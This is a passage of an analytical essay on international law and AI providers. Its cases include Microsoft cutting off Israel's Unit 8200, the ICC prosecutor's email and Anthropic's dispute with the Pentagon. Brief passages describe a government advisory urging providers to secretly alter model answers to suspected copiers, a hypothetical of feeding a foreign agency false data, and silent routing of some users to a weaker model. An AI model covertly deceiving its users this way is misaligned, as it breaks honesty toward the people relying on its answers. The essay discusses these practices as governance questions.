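States also have no agreed international rule. They disagree about whether copying a ministry's email violates its sovereignty, and Trump opposed global AI regulation at the Shenzhen meeting, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). American prosecutors can still charge a hacker without such a rule, because breaking into a bank's network is a crime under American law whether or not Claude wrote the code. The copying advisory shows that Washington will also make a very public accusation without an agreed rule when it cares enough about the harm.

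Neither explanation works for Mali. Searching the calls of a state's own residents is not foreign espionage, and a rule does apply, because Mali is a party to the treaty that protects their privacy. Other governments have probably said little because they would gain little from a quarrel with Mali.

The most likely explanation for the foreign espionage cases is that governments respond to the intruder and the damage, not to the tool. Any American or European response to GTG-20006 may be another accusation against Russia's foreign intelligence service that mentions Claude only briefly or not at all. This is closer to acceptance than to the lack of a rule, because it means officials do not see using a rented model as a separate wrong.

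Comparing how governments respond to the same group's attacks with and without AI would test whether the use of AI matters to them. Midnight Blizzard, the group that Anthropic's evidence points to in GTG-20006, is a good candidate because Western governments have already accused it publicly several times. If they respond in the same way to its AI-assisted intrusions, allowing for differences in damage and the usual delay, the use of AI does not matter to them.

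Votes and drafting proposals at the UN would be better evidence of whether governments accept the practice or want to object but have no rule to invoke. Those that want to object would probably support a text saying that a provider's report puts the supplier state on notice, while those that accept the practice would probably resist it or insist on an exception for espionage. Private diplomatic protests would be stronger evidence still, because they would show whether officials who said nothing in public told Moscow or Beijing that the conduct was unacceptable, and which rule, if any, they cited.

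## Whether AI providers have become actors in world politics

AI providers now investigate foreign intelligence services, accuse them in public and cut off their access to a technology they want. Governments used to do most of this. People disagree about whether these activities make the companies independent powers with foreign policies of their own, instruments of the supplier state, or ordinary firms enforcing their contracts.

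Yotam Berger, a legal scholar at Stanford, comes closest to seeing AI providers as independent powers. In *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (2025), he argues that a private company can now switch off a state's surveillance programme. He calls such companies "surveillance intermediaries", a term Alan Rozenshtein introduced in 2018 for technology firms that limit a government's power to watch people.

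In *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, Michael Froman, president of the American think tank the Council on Foreign Relations, considers it settled that the government, not companies, will decide whether a model or a particular use is too dangerous. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes a "soft nationalization" in which AI companies stay private but increasingly operate like strategic infrastructure.

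Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, holds the contractual view. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (2025), he told employees that the company is "not a government or a country" and, like every company, decides what to offer its customers.

| View | An allied government misuses the service | The supplier state makes a demand |
|---|---|---|
| Independent power | The provider may act against the ally for its own political or moral reasons | The provider may refuse |
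| Instrument of the supplier state | The provider leaves the ally alone unless its own government objects | The provider complies |
| Firm enforcing contracts | The provider acts on evidence of a breach, as it would with any customer | The provider obeys the law but otherwise keeps to its terms |

### Microsoft and Israel's Unit 8200

The best test of how a provider treats an ally involves Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit. In May 2025, after employees and the public complained about the war in Gaza, Microsoft (2025) said two reviews had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people there, or that Israel's defence ministry had broken the company's terms. The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees and read internal documents. Microsoft admitted that it could not see what customers did with software on their own servers, or what the ministry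 did on other companies' clouds.

On 6 August the Guardian and two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that the unit had used Microsoft's Azure cloud since 2022 to store intercepted phone calls between Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Intelligence sources said the unit's own computers could not hold "an entire population's phone calls". By July, 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data were on Microsoft servers in the Netherlands.

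Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling nine days later. The lawyers examined the company's own financial statements, documents and messages but did not open the ministry's files. They found evidence for parts of the Guardian's story, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and AI services. On 25 September Microsoft disabled specified subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services. According to the Guardian article excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Israel/OPT* (2025), Microsoft told Israeli officials that Unit 8200 had violated the company's terms of service.

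Most of Microsoft's relationship with the ministry continued. The company still sold it software, professional services, and other cloud and AI services, including translation, and still helped Israel defend its networks. Amnesty International noted that some of the remaining products served security and military purposes. In Human Rights Watch's *Israel/Palestine* (2025), a group of human rights organisations asked Microsoft to suspend all business that contributed to grave abuses by the Israeli military or other government bodies.

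The ban seems to have done little to stop the surveillance. The unit apparently moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the Guardian's story, and intelligence sources said it planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Amazon did not respond to the newspaper's request for comment. Israeli military officials told local media that they had backed up the data and lost no operational capability, though they had reason to play down the damage. The digital rights group EFF wrote to Google and Amazon with similar concerns about their services to Israel, but neither gave a substantive answer.

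Microsoft closed the inquiry in June 2026 with its findings unchanged. Its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* says the ministry had a chance to show that its use of the disabled services complied with the terms. Microsoft promised a stricter review before it signs national security contracts, new reviews when circumstances change, and clearer guidance for staff. It had already opened an anonymous channel for employees' concerns. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* points out that nobody examined the contents of the military data and that the summary omits staff departures at Microsoft Israel.

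The contractual view explains the form of Microsoft's action well. The company cited a term that applies to every customer, cut off particular services and heard the customer's side. The view explains the timing less well, because the ban on mass surveillance was already in the terms in May, when Microsoft found nothing wrong. Microsoft enforced the ban only after journalists supplied information that, as Smith acknowledged, the company could not get itself without reading a customer's data.

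The view that providers are instruments of the supplier state explains this case poorly. Israel is a close American ally, and there is no public sign that Washington asked for the cut-off. Microsoft had also exercised political and moral judgement in the weeks after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, when it gave Israel emergency help to rescue hostages, approving some requests and denying others outside its normal commercial terms. That looks more like a small, brief foreign policy than contract enforcement.

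### The prosecutor's email

Microsoft's dealings with the International Criminal Court (ICC) concern email rather than AI, but they show what can happen when a supplier's home state targets a customer. On 6 February 2025 Donald Trump imposed sanctions on the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. The Associated Press reported in May that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft account and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service, according to JusticeInfo, a news site on international justice.

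heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court* reports Smith's reply in June that the company had neither ended nor suspended its services to the court. This does not contradict the AP's report, since the court could keep its service while one official lost his account. Microsoft also told Danish media that it had been in contact with the court "throughout the process that resulted in the disconnection of its sanctioned official".

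A Microsoft representative later told a British parliamentary committee that the court, not Microsoft, had made the decision. The company then apologised for an inaccuracy and asked the committee to correct the record, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*. Microsoft still maintains that the court decides which of the court's users have access. The public record therefore does not establish who disconnected Khan or how much choice the court had.

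This case cannot show whether Microsoft is an instrument of the state or an ordinary firm, because either would obey sanctions. The difference hardly matters to the customer, who loses the account in both cases.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

An AI provider that refuses its own government can end up in a dispute with it, as Anthropic did with the Pentagon in 2026. The company had loosened its terms for national security customers but still banned the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". The second ban protects only Americans, so whether the US military could use Claude to watch foreigners was never in dispute.

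In January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) takes the following timeline from a court opinion. On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's Dario Amodei and gave him until the 27th to accept the new language. Anthropic refused on the 26th. On 3 March Hegseth determined that Claude was a "significant supply chain risk", and on 6 March the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days.

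Emil Michael, an under secretary, supplied much of the reasoning. He cited Anthropic's refusal, its ability to alter the model and its safeguards, and an incident in which one of its executives questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Media reports connected the incident to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic suggested that the incident was a misunderstanding, but Michael wrote that it raised concern that the company might disable its software.

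Hegseth made the designation under two laws, and the courts have so far reached different results. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck it down under one of them and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order barring military contractors from doing business with the company, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

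On 25 September the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the other designation, which rests on a broader 2018 procurement law, by two votes to one. The majority held that a company can be a supply chain risk without a bad motive, because the law's definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic said it had no back door or remote switch into the Pentagon's systems. The majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the military cannot keep using old ones. It also rejected the claim of retaliation, finding that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term.

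Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the law as covering deceptive or subversive acts, not a contractor openly enforcing limits the government dislikes. She warned that any company that replaces Anthropic will have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision on the petition has been reported, and the label remains in force.

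Anthropic's refusal is the best evidence that a provider can have a policy of its own. But the company says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, and few competitors will want to follow its example. Anthropic also kept working with other parts of the state. The Cairo Review cites reports from early June that the National Security Agency (NSA), which belongs to the Pentagon, was using Anthropic's Mythos model to find weaknesses in Chinese networks. If those reports are right, Beijing has good reason to see Anthropic as part of the American security effort, despite the company's dispute with Hegseth.

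If the majority is right that a provider's ability to change a model is a security risk to the Pentagon, the risk is greater for a defence ministry in Warsaw or Seoul, which has less influence over the company and must also worry about the US government.

These cases suggest that providers have some independence, but mostly where the law leaves them a choice. Microsoft could limit its business with an Israeli unit, and Anthropic could turn down a contract term. Neither could lawfully ignore American sanctions, and Anthropic complied with the June export order within hours.

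### What providers tell governments

Providers also affect relations between states when they decide which government to inform. They seldom say publicly which governments they told or what they passed on. Anthropic, for example, did not name the authorities it told about the Iranian handbooks on US naval forces. American officials are the most likely recipients when the target is American, but it is much less clear whom a company would tell about an operation against opposition politicians in the Central African Republic.

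No known American law generally requires an AI provider to report foreign espionage on its service. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. These include breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, so surveillance of exiles living in Europe might qualify, though surveillance of Malians in Mali probably would not.

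Most sharing is voluntary, so a target state may learn of an attack only if the company tells it or another government passes on the warning. This gives the provider influence it may not want. An American company that warned Warsaw but not Beijing about similar operations would in effect be choosing sides, even if it considered the warning routine security work.

A foreign government that openly buys an AI service can expect some confidentiality, but mainly from the provider. Microsoft kept its promise not to read the Israeli ministry's files even while investigating the ministry for a serious breach. Anthropic retains data from its strongest models to look for misuse. A customer should therefore check the terms for each product it buys.

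Neither policy protects the customer from the supplier state. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, a valid American legal order can require an American company to hand over data it controls, even data stored in Frankfurt. A ministry can encrypt its stored files with its own keys, but a hosted model normally needs readable text to produce an answer. For better protection, the ministry's government would need an agreement with the state where the data is held. Estonia's 2017 agreement with Luxembourg protects backup copies of Estonian state data there much as if they were in an embassy. But such an agreement would not necessarily stop the United States from demanding data from an American company.

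Secrecy can also keep a provider from learning how a customer uses its services. Microsoft is reviewing how it manages employees with security clearances from foreign governments, according to the Guardian report excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures* (2026). An employee with such a clearance may know what a military customer is doing but be legally barred from telling head office.

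### Government approval of customers

Several reports in 2026 suggested that leading American developers now accept government approval of who may use their strongest models. There is good evidence of this for only one short period. For 18 days, the June export order gave officials that power over two Anthropic models, and in the same weeks another developer agreed to limit its next models to a few partners.

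Froman lists several competing explanations for the June order. One, which does not match the government's public account, is that the order was a response to Anthropic sharing a powerful model with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission. If true, this would imply that officials already expected to approve foreign customers before the order.

Companies have more clearly accepted government involvement before a release. The executive order of 2 June rejected a licensing system and set up a voluntary process in which officials can examine a strong model for up to 30 days. The Cairo Review reports that several AI executives now believe the government expects early access and regular consultation on major launches. A company that depends on officials for contracts and export permission may find it hard to refuse, even though the process is legally voluntary.

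Examining a model is different from approving its customers. An official can test whether a model writes working attack code without knowing that a Polish ministry wants to use it. There is no public evidence that Washington has a standing arrangement to approve foreign customers one by one. If it does, a ministry that is refused service might never learn that the decision was political.

### When a provider's act counts as the state's

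Under the articles on state responsibility, a private provider is not a state organ, and a state is not responsible for everything a company does merely because it owns shares in it. Trump is reportedly interested in taking stakes in leading AI companies, but those stakes alone would not make the companies' decisions acts of the United States.

Under article 8, however, a company's act is the state's if the company carries it out on the state's instructions. If Anthropic finds a Chinese agency using its service and decides to close the account, that is Anthropic's act. If the NSA instead asks Anthropic to leave the account open and feed the agency false technical data, and Anthropic does so, the deception is probably also an act of the United States.

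The September advisory that urged providers to secretly alter their answers to suspected copiers comes close to being an instruction. General advice that a company may ignore is not an instruction, but a request to alter the answers sent to one customer might be.

A binding order is simpler, because the order itself is an official act. The United States is responsible for its sanctions on Khan whether Microsoft or the court disconnected him. Such an order may still be lawful, because a state can usually stop its companies from selling to foreigners unless a trade agreement or other treaty forbids it.

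### Supplying a state at war

Companies that supply armed forces also face risks under the law of war. *From hackers to tech companies* (2025), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), explains that this law applies to technology company employees when their acts are connected to an armed conflict. A related report by the ICRC and the Geneva Academy (2025) found that some companies had served warring parties without understanding the danger to their staff, property and customers.

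AI providers' staff and property are normally civilian and therefore protected from attack, but ICRC guidance warns that both can lose this protection. Property becomes a military objective if its use makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Lawfare gives routers and fibre-optic cables as possible examples, but excludes equipment that supports only a military's medical services or its management of detainees.

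A data centre running a model used to pick targets for an army could meet this test. An attacker would still have to take precautions and avoid excessive harm to civilians, including patients of a hospital that relies on the same computers. Employees lose protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Maintaining a general-purpose model is very unlikely to count, but adjusting targeting software for a particular strike might.

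In theory, a Russian group using Claude against Ukraine could make a data centre in Virginia contribute to Russia's war effort, even without the owner's knowledge. But the United States is not a party to that war, so this would not give Ukraine the right to attack US territory. Destroying the data centre would also bring little advantage if Anthropic could close the account or the group could switch to another model. The danger of attack is much more realistic for a company whose computers are inside a country at war.

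An AI provider can be exposed to attack without being legally liable. *Microsoft Corporation Provided with Notice of Exposure to Liability* (Abolitionist Law Center, 2025) argues that Microsoft's services to Israel could make the company and its officers liable in American and European courts. This is an advocacy group's claim rather than a court ruling. A court would have to examine what the company knew and how much its services contributed to a crime, and the evidence would differ between translation software and a database of intercepted calls.

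The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has advised technology companies since 2023 to monitor how warring parties use their products, according to The Record's *Red Cross says tech companies should protect civilians during conflicts*. This has been hard for Microsoft because it promises not to read its customers' data. The ICRC's *Preventing ICT Threats to Civilian Populations in Times of Armed Conflict* (2026) announces further guidance based on consultations with more than 100 states and other parties.

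### Proposed duties for providers

Berger wants companies to publish clear policies on what security agencies may do with their technology. He asks whether a company that objects to storing intercepted calls in its cloud should also object when the same agency analyses them in Excel. A useful policy would answer that question in advance and state what evidence the provider needs, who decides, and whether an alliance with the supplier state affects the decision.

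Equal treatment would mean applying the same test to similar conduct by different user states, though not always the same penalty. The Iranian units on Claude bypassed a regional block, while Israel's defence ministry was openly a customer, so it was reasonable to give the ministry a hearing before the final decision. Israel's status as an ally would not have been a good reason to tolerate the surveillance itself. The duty of equal treatment would also have to cover the whole industry, since a state that loses one supplier can move to a competitor, as Unit 8200 reportedly planned to do.

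A duty of notice would require the provider to tell the customer what it had allegedly done and what service it was losing. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it informed users if a safeguard passed their request to a weaker model, except in cases of suspected copying. Researchers objected, and two days later the company apologised and made those cases visible too, according to the Stimson Center. Public bodies have an even stronger reason to want notice, because they may base decisions on a weaker model's answers without realising it.

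Advance notice can give the user time to move its data before the provider acts. Unit 8200 apparently did this before Microsoft acted, though the Guardian's story, rather than Microsoft, had alerted it. Providers should therefore be free to suspend an account immediately during an attack, or when the user has lied about who it is, and explain afterwards. A customer that has been honest about its identity and runs a hospital or tax service should get a warning, time to retrieve its data and an appeal to someone who did not make the original decision.

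It is less clear who would enforce these duties. Berger suggests that American lawmakers consider whether the federal government should have a say in such decisions, or whether a regulator should oversee them, but he also warns of hasty restrictions. An American regulator would make companies more accountable at home, but it would also reduce their independence abroad. If Congress gave providers public authority to decide which foreign agencies may use AI, the providers' decisions could count as acts of the United States under article 5. Foreign governments would have more reason to trust an international panel, although American companies would still have to follow American law if it conflicted with the panel's decisions.

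### Whether providers can be neutral

Critics of equal treatment can argue that a provider cannot be neutral and should not try. Its staff, computers and bank accounts are under some government's control. OpenAI openly gives the United States a special role, and Anthropic excludes customers from China. Neutrality may also be morally wrong, because a neutral company would treat Danish police running a court-supervised investigation the same as an Iranian unit keeping files on dissidents.

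An article in the Cairo Review argues that Anthropic too often combines the claim that powerful AI needs strict safety rules with the claim that America should stay ahead of China. In its view, when a company takes sides this way, Chinese officials are likely to treat a real safety warning as an attempt to hold their country back.

Supporters of equal treatment can accept that providers will never be neutral between governments and still ask them to hold every government to the same standards of conduct. A rule against monitoring people without independent legal authorisation would favour Denmark over Iran because of how each country's agencies work, and an allied agency that ignored its courts would also break the rule. When American law is a provider's only reason for refusing a customer, the provider could say so instead of suggesting that the customer had done something wrong.

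This reply is persuasive for surveillance but weaker for espionage, where Danish and Chinese officers may do much the same thing to a foreign ministry's network. A provider that helps one and bans the other is choosing a side, even if its contract terms refer only to conduct. It could refuse both, but it would lose government business and, given the Pentagon case, its own government might penalize it. Or it could openly help its allies, but other states would then be right to treat it as a participant in their rivalry with the United States.
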